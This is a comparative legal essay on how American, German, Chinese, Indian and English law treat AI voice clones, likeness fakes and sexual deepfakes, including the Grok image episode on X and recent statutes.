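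A general-purpose model probably escapes the third kind of liability. People use a chatbot or an image generator for thousands of things, so its main function is not to imitate anybody. It imitates no one in particular until a user names a target, and its developer may know that some users make fakes without knowing about any specific one. The rule is hard to apply even to a tool that only clones voices, because it will copy any voice it receives. A "nudify" app raises the same difficulty.

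The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) instead read the rule as aimed at whoever is responsible for any AI platform on which users can create audio tracks. However, the wording it quotes refers only to "an individual's" likeness, while the enacted text requires a particular, identifiable individual, which seems to narrow the rule a good deal. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, cautions that nobody yet knows how courts will read "primary purpose or function".

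The rule would more plausibly apply to a model trained to sing like a particular star and then shared online. It might also apply to a company like Lovo, if a court considered the "Kyle Snow" voice separately from the whole product. That choice could decide many cases, because almost any dedicated clone can be part of larger software with innocent uses.

A general developer could still face the second kind of liability if it also runs the product. Suppose a chatbot posts a realistic fake of a singer on a public account, and the company leaves it up after she complains. The company has then made her likeness available to the public, and her complaint makes it hard for the company to deny knowing that she objects. A complaint also helps prove knowledge in defamation cases.

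The ELVIS Act also lets a record company with an exclusive contract sue on an artist's behalf, which helps musicians who cannot afford lawyers. But the label may care more about a fake song that competes with its catalogue than about a humiliating video of the artist.

### Two suits over real people in AI products

Two lawsuits from early 2026 test how far the older laws apply when an AI company uses a real person's identity in its own product. In January, David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, sued Google in California. He alleges that the male voice in the podcast-style summaries made by NotebookLM, Google's research assistant, imitates his. Google says it paid a professional actor for the voice.

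If Google is right, the case resembles Oetken's example of a newcomer who happens to sound like Lehrman. A person with a similar voice must be free to work, and a company must be free to hire him. Midler won against Ford because the company had set out to copy her voice. Greene will need evidence of how Google chose and shaped the voice, not just testimony from friends who thought it was him.

In March the investigative journalist Julia Angwin filed a proposed class action in New York against Superhuman, which makes the writing assistant Grammarly. Its "Expert Review" feature had presented AI-written editing suggestions under the names of well-known authors and academics without their consent. The company withdrew the feature.

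Angwin's claim looks simpler than Greene's because it doesn't require comparing two voices. New York's statute covers names, and the company sold a product that used the experts' names. A disclaimer that the experts had no connection with the product might defeat a trademark claim, which depends on confusion, but it does not replace the written consent that New York requires. The company's better argument would be that software must be able to discuss writers and their published work. That is true of a chatbot answering a question about an author, but much less so of a feature that uses her name as a selling point.

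### Where free speech limits the claim

The First Amendment prevents the right of publicity from giving people control over everything others say about them. New York's courts do not apply the state's statute to newsworthy uses. Tennessee's law lists news, commentary, satire and parody among its exceptions, but only to the extent that the First Amendment protects the particular use.

For creative works, many courts ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that the artist has added something significant rather than merely reproduced the person. In 2001, California's Supreme Court applied this test and ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with a realistic drawing of the Three Stooges. A federal appeals court had earlier used a different balancing test to protect trading cards that caricatured baseball players. Goodyear counts at least five tests. According to Right of Publicity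 Roadmap, the transformative-use test may no longer be secure, because the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed a similar idea in copyright law in 2023.

David Taylor-Robinson would have a clear case in an American court against whoever made or commissioned the fake videos of him promoting a probiotic. The defendants would have no serious free speech defence, because the videos were advertisements rather than news or parody, and they imitated his likeness without transforming it in the legal sense. If the professor sued over an obvious cartoon that mocked his views on public health, he would lose.

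In 2018 a California appeals court rejected a claim by the film star Olivia de Havilland, then 101, over a television drama in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her. The court held that the producers did not need her permission to tell a story about her, even with invented dialogue. It did not consider whether they would have needed permission to use an AI replica of de Havilland as she looked and sounded in the 1960s.

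The series is not satire, and the news exception helps the producers only a little because the scenes are partly invented. The producers would argue that the court should decide whether the series as a whole is transformative, since de Havilland's likeness is one ingredient of a new story. De Havilland would point to a 2013 ruling for Ryan Hart, a college quarterback whose likeness appeared in a football video game. The court held that the game had not transformed him because it showed him doing what he was famous for, much as a replica of an actress shows her acting.

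Tennessee's statute is more direct than the California test, under which a court could reasonably decide either way. It lets producers represent a real person in a film unless they intend to create, and do create, the false impression of an authentic recording in which that person took part. A clear notice on screen might therefore protect the series, even though the star would lose the fee and any say over what her double does.

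### What is the right for?

*The Right of Publicity Can Save Actors from Deepfake Armageddon* (Preminger and Kugler, 2024) proposes an approach that would favour de Havilland. They argue that the protection for creative works made sense when producers had only actors, make-up and clumsy avatars, none of which could take the star's place. A deepfake can replace her in the film and can also make it seem that she did things she never did. They would therefore treat realistic replicas as a distinct kind of use, with a higher bar for First Amendment protection, and require permission for many creative uses of them.

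Requiring permission is a problem because it gives the subject a veto. A studio making a critical drama about a living politician would have to do without a replica or accept the politician's terms. It could still tell the story with an actor, so the restriction seems tolerable for most drama. It is less tolerable for a documentary that reconstructs a real speech of which no recording exists. Any such rule would need an exception for that kind of use, and judges would then have to weigh individual cases again.

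Goodyear is more concerned with people who don't appear on camera for a living. He would restore the idea of dignity that Warren and Brandeis began with, and have courts ask whether the defendant gained any advantage, commercial or not. He points out that deepfakes harm private people at least as much as stars, that money seldom repairs the humiliation, and that whoever makes a fake has picked that person for a reason. Public opinion seems to support him, since people in a study he cites thought worse of deepfakes of friends and private individuals than of deepfakes of celebrities.

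Goodyear's plan depends on courts being free to drop the commercial requirement. They may be where judges made the law, as in California, but New York's legislature wrote "advertising" and "trade" into its statute, and judges cannot delete those words. Dropping the requirement could also weaken Goodyear's argument that platforms should face these claims under the intellectual property exception to Section 230. The claim in Hepp fell within that exception because Pennsylvania's statute protects commercial value, and a claim based more on injured dignity resembles intellectual property less.

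Free speech lawyers may make the more basic objection that the commercial requirement, although it leaves out victims who deserve help, also blocks claims over gossip, protest and criticism without a trial. Almost anyone who uses another person's picture gains some advantage from it, if only attention. Goodyear answers that existing free speech tests can separate good uses from bad more carefully than a blanket ban on deepfakes would. But a blogger who has to guess which of five tests a court will apply, and then pay a lawyer to argue it, may just delete the picture. Goodyear accepts that some people would send false complaints to get true material removed, and he suggests letting the poster file a counter-notice.

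A narrower rule that covers only realistic replicas viewers would take for the real person would meet much of this objection and still help most victims. The NO FAKES bill in Congress takes a version of this approach.

Even a strong right of publicity does little to protect someone who has signed it away. A Tennessee appeals court held that a parent's consent to the use of a child's photograph in advertising still covered new advertisements decades later. Preminger and Kugler want courts to require a separate, explicit licence for deepfakes instead of inferring permission from old or general consents. That would have helped the child in the photograph, but it would do less for a film extra whose studio asks for a face scan and perpetual rights in exchange for a day's pay, as studios allegedly proposed during the 2023 actors' strike. The studio can make its demand explicit, and the extra may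 still need the work.

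## How do other countries protect a person's face and voice?

Many civil-law countries give everyone, famous or not, a right over their own face and voice. A schoolteacher can enforce it against a cruel joke as well as an advertisement, whereas in several American states she would lose a publicity claim because her identity has no market value. India's courts have developed a right that mainly helps celebrities. England has no general right of this kind, so victims have to fit their cases into older claims.

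Civil-law lawyers regard image and voice as parts of the person, like honour and privacy, and the basic rule is that nobody may use them without consent. *Deepfakes and the law* (2026), a comparison of Germany, Italy, Spain and China by the law firm DLA Piper, finds that personality rights are the main legal means of challenging deepfakes in all four. The details differ, partly because the EU has never harmonised these rights. In Spain, manipulating someone's picture without permission can be unlawful even if nobody publishes the result. A Spanish draft law would expressly cover AI versions of a person's image or voice, and would make clear that posting a photograph on social media does not permit others to reuse it elsewhere.

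Market value still matters in these countries, because it often determines how much money a successful claimant receives.

### Germany's consent rule

Germany's Art Copyright Act, in force since 1907, protects people's portraits. Under section 22, people may distribute or publicly display a portrait only with the consent of the person it shows. If that person was paid to pose, the law presumes consent in cases of doubt. For ten years after the person's death, consent must come from close relatives. The law was passed partly because of a scandal in 1898, when two photographers got into the room where Otto von Bismarck lay dead and took his picture.

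Section 23 lists four exceptions:

- portraits from "contemporary history", which courts now apply mainly to newsworthy events
- pictures in which people appear only incidentally in a landscape or other place
- pictures of assemblies, processions and similar events
- portraits that nobody commissioned, if showing them serves a higher interest of art

None of these exceptions applies if publication would violate a legitimate interest of the person shown, so a judge often still has to weigh both sides' interests. Breaking the rule is also a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, but prosecutors act only at the victim's request. Courts can order the destruction of unlawful portraits, and of equipment meant solely for copying them, even if nobody was at fault. The drafters had printing plates in mind, but a lawyer might argue that the provision also covers an AI model trained only to reproduce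 one person's face. No court seems to have considered this argument.

Section 22 covers more than photographs of the actual person. In 1999 the Federal Court of Justice accepted that an advertisement showed Marlene Dietrich's likeness even though a lookalike had posed for it. DLA Piper concludes that the section also covers an AI image if viewers can recognise a real person in it, and that the exceptions will rarely help the maker of a deepfake. It is enough if the victim's acquaintances would recognise her. However, the section covers only distribution and display, so making a fake and keeping it private does not break it. In that case the victim would have to rely on the general personality right, which German courts also use against false statements by AI, and the outcome would be less certain.

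### A cloned dubbing voice in Berlin

No German statute specifically protects the voice, so courts protect it through the general personality right too. A Hamburg court did so in 1989, in a case about an impersonator who imitated a dead comedian. On 20 August 2025, LG Berlin II (2025) extended this protection to cover imitation by AI. The published judgment omits the parties' names, but heise online's *Personal rights* identifies the claimant as the German voice of Bruce Willis, and CMS's *Lehmann v. YouTube* (2026) gives his surname. Lehmann sued the operator of a YouTube channel with 190,000 subscribers, not YouTube itself.

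The operator had published two videos mocking the government then in office, narrated by an AI voice that sounded like Lehmann's. Both ended by directing viewers to his online shop, which sold products such as "woke zero" T-shirts. He said he had merely picked a heroic-sounding voice that the software suggested, and had paid for the right to use it. He also argued that viewers would think of Willis, not Lehmann.

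The judges rejected all of these arguments. They saw no difference between a clone and a human impersonator. They noted that everyone knows Willis is not German and that somebody dubs his films, and that some commenters had named Lehmann. The payment to the software company did not matter because nobody had shown that Lehmann had let that company make or sell a copy of his voice.

The operator had already promised to stop, so the case was about money. Lehmann asked for a notional licence fee, under the rule that someone who benefits from what belongs to another must pay for its value. The court based the fee on what reasonable parties would have agreed, regardless of whether Lehmann would have accepted the job. An agent who had found him work for years testified that he was the most-booked advertising voice in Germany, with fees for video advertising starting at about €1,800 for limited use.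 The court awarded the full €2,000 per video he had requested, a little above that starting fee because of the channel's size and the lack of any time limit. He received €4,000 in total, plus €1,155.80 for lawyers' fees and interest.

A claim for a licence fee is easier to win than a claim for damages under German law, because the claimant does not have to prove fault or a grave violation. But it requires commercial use, and the fee follows the market price, so someone whose voice nobody hires might receive very little. It is also a weak deterrent, because apart from legal costs, the operator pays roughly what an honest customer would have paid.

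### China's Civil Code

China protects a person's face and voice by statute, in articles 1018 to 1023 of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020).

Article 1018 of China's Civil Code gives every natural person a right to their likeness, defined as an external image, in any medium, by which others can identify them. Article 1019 bans making, using or publicising a likeness without consent, and specifically mentions falsifying someone's image with information technology. Because the ban covers making a likeness, it applies to fakes that are never shared, which section 22 of the German Act does not cover. The owner of the copyright in a portrait also needs the sitter's consent to publish it.

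Article 1020 permits five kinds of reasonable use without consent. People may use images that are already public for private study, teaching and research. Use is also allowed when it is unavoidable in news reporting or in showing a public place, and when it is necessary for state bodies. The fifth exception is vaguer and covers use that protects the public interest or the person's own lawful interests.

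Articles 1021 and 1022 of China's Civil Code would help a film extra who signs away a face scan for a day's pay. Courts must interpret disputed clauses in favour of the person shown. If the contract sets no clear term, either side can end it at any time with reasonable notice. Even with a fixed term, the person shown can withdraw for a good reason, but may have to compensate the other side. Article 1023 extends the protection of likeness to the voice, with any necessary adjustments. A victim can demand an apology or an end to the violation at any time, whereas New York allows one year to sue.

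### Five companies and one voice in Beijing

A dubbing artist surnamed Yin found that videos on popular apps used his voice for words he had never spoken. He traced them to a text-to-speech product and sued five companies for 600,000 yuan. On 23 April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled largely in his favour.

National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025) translates the Supreme People's Court's account of how Yin's voice passed from company to company. A cultural media company hired Yin to record audio and owned the copyright in the recording. It gave the audio to a software company, which used it to build the AI voice and sold that voice through another company's cloud platform. An "intelligent technology" company bought the voice through an intermediary and ran the platform where the public used it.

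| Company | Role | Money | Apology | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural media company | Owned the recording and passed it on | Jointly liable for 250,000 yuan | None; Yin had not asked for one | At fault, because Yin had not agreed to AI use |
| Software company | Developer of the AI voice | Jointly liable for 250,000 yuan | Yes | At fault, for the same reason |
| Intelligent technology company | Deployer, offering the voice to the public | None | Yes | Paid a reasonable price and reasonably believed that the voice was licensed |
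| Shanghai network technology company | Cloud platform that sold the voice | None | None | Not at fault |
| Technology development company | Purchasing intermediary | None | None | Not at fault |

A case summary by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, gives the reasons for the first three outcomes. *China's First AI Voice Personality Rights Infringement Rulings and Implications*, by the law firm Marks & Clerk, gives the reasons for the last two and reports that nobody appealed. It also reports an apology by the media company, but the other two accounts do not.

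The court held that using Yin's voice without consent was enough to make the deployer apologise, but that damages required fault. The cloud platform and the intermediary may have avoided liability entirely because they faced only a claim for money. The judges did not need to order anyone to stop because the products were already offline. They based the damages on the circumstances, the price of comparable products and how often people had played the audio.

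The court held that owning the copyright in a voice recording does not include permission to build an AI copy of the voice. This ruled out what would have been the media company's defence, and it means a performer does not lose control of their voice by selling a recording.

The deployer in Beijing paid nothing because it had reason to trust its supplier. In Berlin, a buyer in the same position could still owe a licence fee, because that claim does not depend on fault. The Beijing approach puts the cost on the companies that knew where the voice came from and could most easily have prevented the problem by asking Yin. But it works only if courts check whether the buyer's trust was reasonable, because otherwise a company can protect itself by never asking where a voice came from.

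### Who must recognise the voice?

The Beijing court held that an AI voice falls within a person's rights if the general public, or the public within a certain range, can identify that person from its tone and style of speaking. Eight months later, a court in Chengdu applied a much stricter test. According to Marks & Clerk's *China New Ruling on Non-Infringement of Personality Rights by AI Voice*, a professional voice actor complained that an app's "Meng Shuai" voice was his. His four reports put the similarity between 88% and 95%, while the company's two put it at about 65% and 63%. The judges listened to the voice and decided that the general public would not connect it with him. They said he had to tolerate similar voices "within reasonable limits".

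In Beijing, the software company had admitted using only Yin's recordings. In Chengdu, the company said it had trained its model on open-source or licensed data. The court did not make it show what it had used, which is the weakest part of the ruling. A company should be free to offer a voice that happens to sound like somebody's, but only the Chengdu company had the training records that would show whether the resemblance was an accident.

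Requiring the general public to recognise a voice also makes fame a condition again. Most voice actors are unknown to listeners but well known to the advertisers who hire them, and a clone takes those customers away. In May 2025 the Supreme People's Court chose Yin's case as a "typical case". This favours the Beijing test but may not settle the matter, because typical cases guide lower courts without binding them.

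### India's right without a statute

No Indian statute names a personality right. *Borrowed Clothes* (Verma, 2026) reports that in almost any week of 2026, a film star, cricketer or television personality brought the same complaint to the Delhi High Court. The judges started from a 1994 Supreme Court ruling, which held that using someone's name or likeness without consent, in advertising or otherwise, can violate their right to privacy.

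In *Anil Kapoor v. Simply Life India & Ors* (2023), the Delhi High Court barred sixteen defendants from exploiting the name, image, voice or persona of Anil Kapoor, a well-known actor. He had complained about T-shirts, ringtones, AI images that merged his face with those of actresses, fake pornography, and a company that charged fees by pretending he would appear as a motivational speaker. Justice Prathiba Singh relied on his constitutional right to privacy and dignity, and on his right to a livelihood, since endorsements are a major source of income for celebrities. She also drew on dilution and tarnishment, concepts that usually protect brands.

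The Bombay High Court's *Arijit Singh v. Codible Ventures LLP* (2024) set out a test requiring that the claimant be a celebrity, that people be able to identify the claimant from the defendant's use, and that the use be for commercial gain. Singh, one of India's most popular singers, easily met the test. It is close to the narrower American publicity laws and far from the German rule.

Justice R.I. Chagla also held that merely offering an AI tool that turns any voice into a celebrity's, without permission, violates the celebrity's rights. Taken literally, this would cover every general voice-cloning tool, whereas Tennessee's law covers only tools whose "primary purpose" is producing a person's voice or likeness without permission. The facts of the case were narrower: one website offered models under Singh's name and photograph, another had a page on producing his voice, and somebody had allegedly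 uploaded 456 of his songs to a third. The judge ruled before any defendant had a chance to reply. According to a WIPO article, some tools now need only a few seconds of audio, so even a voicemail greeting may be enough to clone someone's voice, but the Bombay test covers only celebrities.

A Delhi court has since relaxed the first requirement a little. According to Hogan Lovells' *Akira Nandan v. Sambhawaami Studios LLP & Ors*, its January 2026 order protected a man who was not a celebrity but had a "noticeable presence" in entertainment.

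### Orders against "Ashok Kumar"

Indian claimants often do not know who made a fake, so they sue "Ashok Kumar", India's equivalent of John Doe. One example is the Delhi High Court's *Abhishek Sharma vs Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2026), where the defendants also include Facebook and Instagram accounts. Judges usually grant the first order without hearing the other side. The order binds whoever turns out to be responsible and, more usefully, gives platforms and internet providers a list of links to remove.

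This approach suits anonymous fakes because a court can act within days and the claimant doesn't have to identify anyone first. It would have helped David Taylor-Robinson, who could not identify the person behind the fake supplement videos of him. But nobody in court represents the people whose posts are removed. The Kapoor order required internet providers to take down 44 links immediately. Most were for merchandise, short videos or pornography, but the list also included a 2014 blog post, a discussion forum thread and a page of AI pictures of Bollywood actors as "oversized people". The judge gave no reasons for individual links. She also ordered the government to block any other link carrying pornographic videos of Kapoor, which is easier to defend because the category is clear.

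Chagla was more careful with defendants who had posted tutorials on cloning celebrity voices, ordering them to cut the references to Singh instead of removing whole videos. He also limited the takedown order to links that Singh had identified and allowed defendants to ask for changes.

Broad personality-rights orders are riskier when they protect politicians. *Delhi High Court Protects Actor And BJP MP Kangana Ranaut's Personality Rights* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports an October order for a sitting member of parliament that covered deepfakes and false quotations. Fabricating a politician's words is wrong, but defamation law already deals with it and has stronger safeguards. When the politician Raghav Chadha objected to AI posts, he did not press his personality claim at the interim stage. The court therefore applied the defamation rule that a judge should ban speech before trial only in exceptional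 cases, such as when the material is plainly false or malicious. RawLaw's *Delhi High Court Orders Takedown of Six Vulgar AI Posts* reports that the court ordered six posts removed and refused a blanket ban on political satire. Politicians have little reason to accept this stricter test if they can get a broad order by calling the same complaint a personality claim.

Some Delhi judges have noticed the problem. The Delhi High Court (2025) told one group of claimants to bring a separate action over parody, satire and criticism so that both sides could argue the point, and it postponed the summonses to four defendants. In August 2026 Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani warned that the right as claimed "may be over broad". He protected the educator Alakh Pandey only against sexually vulgar content, unlicensed commercial use and impersonation, according to *Personality Rights Can't Extinguish Caricature,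 Lampooning Or Parody Unless Commercial Exploitation* (Thapliyal, 2026). Internet providers could block copies of the banned websites only after checking that they were copies.

Bhambhani's three categories are a much better model than a general ban on using someone's "persona". A good order would also list the links, give a reason for each and expire unless the claimant returns to court. Few of these cases seem to reach a full judgment, although Thyagarajan's *Delhi High Court bars misuse of AI deepfakes* reports a permanent injunction for the television journalist Rajat Sharma. Until more cases do, the limits of the right will depend heavily on which judge hears the case.

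### What English law covers and misses

English courts have repeatedly refused to create an image right. Claimants mostly rely on passing off, a claim against a trader who presents goods as another trader's. They must prove that they have a reputation that attracts customers (goodwill), that the defendant misrepresented a connection with them, and that this caused damage.

A person can sue for passing off over a faked endorsement. In 2002 the racing driver Eddie Irvine won against a radio station that had altered a photograph of him, replacing the mobile phone in his hand with a radio bearing its name. The Court of Appeal later set his damages at £25,000, the minimum fee he would have charged, which is much the same method as in Berlin. Rihanna won in 2015 over a Topshop T-shirt with her picture on it, but only because buyers might have thought she had approved it. Otherwise, the shop could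 have sold it. It is less certain whether passing off protects voices. In 1959 the actor Alastair Sim failed to get an interim order against a Heinz advertisement that used an imitation of his voice.

The case of Taylor-Robinson, who works in Liverpool, shows the gap. The supplement videos misrepresented a connection with him, but a professor who sells nothing may have no goodwill in the legal sense. He might have a stronger claim in libel. In 1931 the House of Lords allowed an amateur golfer's claim over a chocolate advertisement that used his caricature, because people might think he had taken money for it. Taylor-Robinson could make the same argument about the supplement videos.

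In the other main claim, misuse of private information, the court decides whether the victim had a reasonable expectation of privacy and then weighs the victim's privacy against freedom of expression. Naomi Campbell won such a claim in 2004 over photographs of her outside a Narcotics Anonymous meeting. The Court of Appeal held in 2006 that information can be private whether or not it is true, so a fake video of a man in a cancer ward might support a claim. The fake supplement videos would not, because they showed nothing private.

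### Satire and honest buyers

English law is fairly lenient toward satirists because people rarely mistake an obvious parody for an endorsement. Countries that by default require consent to use a person's face or voice need an exception for satire.

The Berlin defendant argued that his videos were satire. The judges accepted that they had satirical content but noted that they mocked the government, not Lehmann or Willis, and that he could go on mocking it in another voice. That reasoning is convincing. Their finding that commercial use predominated is less so, because it rested largely on his online shop, and many political video-makers sell merchandise. Someone who cloned a minister's voice to ridicule that minister should have a much stronger defence, even if they also sold merchandise. The court left open whether a clone that seems to be the real person speaking is always unlawful without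 consent, even in art.

An earlier German case suggests a workable way to separate protected satire from misleading images. In 2005 the Federal Constitutional Court considered a magazine's satirical montage that put the head of Deutsche Telekom's chief executive on another body and slightly stretched his face. The court held that readers can recognise a caricature as exaggeration, but a picture resembling a photograph implies that the person really looks like that, so hidden distortion does not deserve the same protection. Satirists can stay safe by making the exaggeration visible or labelling the fake. The Berlin court counted the missing label against the defendant.

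Chinese satirists have less to rely on. The exceptions in article 1020 do not mention parody. A separate article protects reasonable use in news reporting and media scrutiny. Another requires courts to weigh the purpose, method and consequences of the act, so a comedian's defence would depend on how a judge weighed those factors.

Businesses that buy AI voices usually cannot tell whose voice they have bought. Marks & Clerk advises obtaining two consents, one for the original recording and one specifically for AI use. That is easy when a company hires an actor, but much harder for a service that clones whatever its users upload, because the service never deals with the person speaking.

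## Which law fits fake sexual images?

In the United States, victims of fake sexual images do best under statutes written for such images, because each of the older privacy claims leaves a gap. But most of these statutes cover only the person who publishes an image or the platform that hosts it. Few cover the company whose AI made it, and an appeals court has put the most direct of these, in Minnesota, on hold. Some other countries, including England, also punish users who create such an image, even if they never share it.

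### Grok on X, December 2025 to January 2026

xAI's chatbot Grok has a public account on the social network X, where users could ask it to alter a photograph that someone else had posted. Paying subscribers could do this from December 2024. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, X opened image generation to everyone a year later.

Demand surged after 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk, who controls both xAI and X, posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users wanted pictures of real women and children undressed or in swimwear, and the results appeared publicly on X.

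The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated the widely quoted figure of 3 million sexualised images from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. An AI tool classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and the Center applied that 65% share to the total. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, which gives an estimate of about 23,000 overall. Because that count is so small, chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

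The 3 million figure covers more than intimate fakes. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center included any photorealistic image of a person in underwear or swimwear and did not look at what users had asked for. Some images may show invented people, or users who wanted a picture of themselves. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women, checked a selection by hand, and still estimated at least 1.8 million. The number that showed nudity matters legally because many statutes do not cover images of people in bikinis.

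On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users. Six days later it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and DW reported that this applied to subscribers too. Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual content in private. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X.

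### Four privacy torts and one fake photograph

Suppose a student copies a clothed photo of a classmate from her public profile, uses an AI tool to fake a nude version, and sends it to a few friends. All four American privacy torts seem relevant, but the classmate might lose on every one.

An intrusion claim requires that someone deliberately intruded on another person's solitude or private affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. It does not require publication, so it could apply to a fake that stays on one person's phone. But copying a picture that anyone can see is not an intrusion. The claim is a little stronger if the picture was private. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, Jessica Guistolise told state legislators that a man she had trusted for over 20 years had made pornographic images of her from a family photograph on her private Facebook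 account, though he could reply that she had let him see the photograph.

The second tort, disclosure of private facts, covers publicizing something true that the public has no legitimate interest in. It works well against someone who leaks a real nude photograph. But the student can answer that he disclosed no fact, because the body in the picture is not his classmate's.

False light fits better, since the picture is false and he knew it. But the tort requires publicity, which normally means reaching the public at large or so many people that the matter is bound to become public, and a handful of friends is probably too few. Some states, including Minnesota, reject the claim. In 1998 Minnesota's Supreme Court considered a real photograph of two women in a shower, which had allegedly circulated after they took their film to Wal-Mart for developing. The court adopted the other three privacy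 torts but not false light. A Minnesotan therefore has a privacy claim over a leaked nude photograph, but probably not over a fake one.

Appropriation, like the right of publicity, requires the taker to benefit, often commercially. The student gained some amusement at most, so the tort may fit the company better. X's head of product reported record engagement in early January, though he did not mention the images, and X then made image generation a paid feature. The company would reply that it profited from the tool, not from any particular woman's likeness.

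### Does it matter whether anyone believes the picture?

Legal scholars disagree about what makes an intimate fake wrong. Some treat it as defamation, because viewers come to believe falsely that the woman shown posed naked or had sex on camera. Others treat it as a violation of privacy, because it exposes her sexually without her consent, even if everyone knows the picture is fake. *Pornographic Deep Fakes* (Keren-Paz, 2025) lists writers on both sides and argues for the privacy view, mainly with English law in mind.

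The Grok episode is a good test of the two accounts. When Grok replies to a photo with an altered version, anyone reading the thread can see that the new picture is fake. A defamation claim would probably fail, as Jerry Falwell's did, because no reasonable viewer would take the picture as fact. A false light claim would have the same problem. But the women were humiliated almost as much as if viewers had believed the pictures were real.

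Keren-Paz compares private information to a gene with several variants. If what a person's naked body looks like is private, then every published version of it is private, accurate or not. He also argues that if victims had to sue in privacy over real images and in defamation over fake ones, they would have to dispute in court whether the picture showed their own body, which is what they want people to stop discussing. A privacy claim spares the judge from holding that a woman's reputation falls when people see her naked.

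The defamation account has some advantages. It explains the harm a convincing fake does once it circulates without its context, for example when an employer finds it. Because it requires a false statement of fact, it also does not cover obvious satire. Keren-Paz would extend liability to drawings and crude fakes that nobody could mistake for photographs, which might include a cartoon of a naked president. He also notes that some scholars think the privacy tort should protect only true information, and that an English court may refuse to hear a privacy claim that is really about reputation. In the United States, the disclosure tort would need rewriting to support his argument.

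Privacy seems the better explanation of what happened on X, but it needs a limit. One workable limit is to cover only images that look like photographs, even if they are labelled as fake. California's civil statute on sexual deepfakes (Civil Code section 1708.86) comes close to this, because a disclaimer is no defence.

### The Take It Down Act and the DEFIANCE bill

The main federal law is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. Its first part makes it a crime to knowingly publish real or synthetic intimate images without consent, and took effect at once, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. For a fake of an adult, federal prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. A fake counts if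 a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture. That test seems to concern how the picture looks, so labelling the image as fake would probably not protect the publisher.

The second part requires platforms to have a process for reporting such images, and to remove a reported image and identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. It covers websites and apps that provide a forum for users' content, as Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains. The Federal Trade Commission has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026, four months too late to help the women on X, and can seek $53,088 per violation. Victims can complain to the Commission but cannot sue under the Act.

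Requiring fast removal also leads platforms to take down lawful material. The Act protects a platform that removes such material in good faith and sets no penalty for a false report, so a cautious platform will take down nearly anything that somebody reports. This is probably acceptable for nude pictures of private individuals, but it is more troubling for news photographs.

Neither part of the Act mentions making an image. X must remove a fake that Grok posts there, but a tool that only returns a picture to the user who asked for it is not obviously a forum. Prosecuting xAI over Grok's public posts would also be hard, because "knowingly" suggests that someone at the company must have known about the image before Grok posted it. The Act's definition of an intimate image covers nudity and sexual acts, so most of the bikini pictures fall outside it.

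The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue, under federal law, people who knowingly make such fakes in order to share them or who knowingly share them. Victims could recover $150,000 without proving a loss, or $250,000 if the fake was linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Because the bill also requires proof that the person acted knowingly, it suits a claim against a former boyfriend better than one against a developer. The Senate passed it in January 2026, during the Grok scandal, but the House does not seem to have passed it.

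By June 2026, 48 states had laws on sexual deepfakes of adults, AI-made child abuse images or both, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*.

### Should making the image be a crime?

In England and Wales, sharing a fake intimate image has been a specific offence since January 2024. Since February 2026 it has also been an offence to create one of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create it. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone shared the image or meant to cause distress. The definition of an intimate image is wider than the American federal one because it includes images of people in underwear.

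South Korea went further in 2024 by punishing people who possess or watch sexual deepfakes. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise producing such fakes and then making them publicly accessible, but lets each country decide whether to criminalise creating them privately.

Keren-Paz would not impose tort liability on people who create a fake for their own use, though he sees a good case for it if the person shown finds out. The best argument for making creation an offence is the effect that finding out has on that person. Guistolise learned that the same man had made images of more than 80 other women, and she told legislators that when she goes out to dinner, she wonders who in the room knows she is one of them. She cannot know whether the images will spread, and by the time they do, a law against sharing is of little use. The argument against the offence is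 that the state would be punishing private fantasy, which it does not do when someone draws a nude by hand. But a photorealistic file that its owner can send to thousands of people in a second is more dangerous than a drawing, which probably justifies the offence, though perhaps not a prison sentence in every case.

These offences are aimed at users. In December 2025, the British government announced a separate offence for people who create or supply nudification tools. Ministers said it would target tools built for that purpose, so it might not cover general image generators.

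### Minnesota's ban on the tool

The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person or doing it for them. Nudifying means adding an intimate part that the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belonged to the person pictured. A conventional photo editor is exempt, because its user needs technical skill. Victims can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages and legal fees, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful use. The owner can be liable without knowing about the particular image.

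All but one of the 198 legislators who voted supported the law. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before it took effect. The company accepts that the state probably has a compelling interest in stopping people from making and distributing nude images of others without consent. But it argues in its complaint that the law also bans satire, and includes pictures of President Trump in scant clothing as examples (quoted in MPR News, 2026). xAI also objects that the law has no safe harbour for companies that try in good faith to prevent such images, and that it covers images that the person shown has agreed to (Fortune, 2026).

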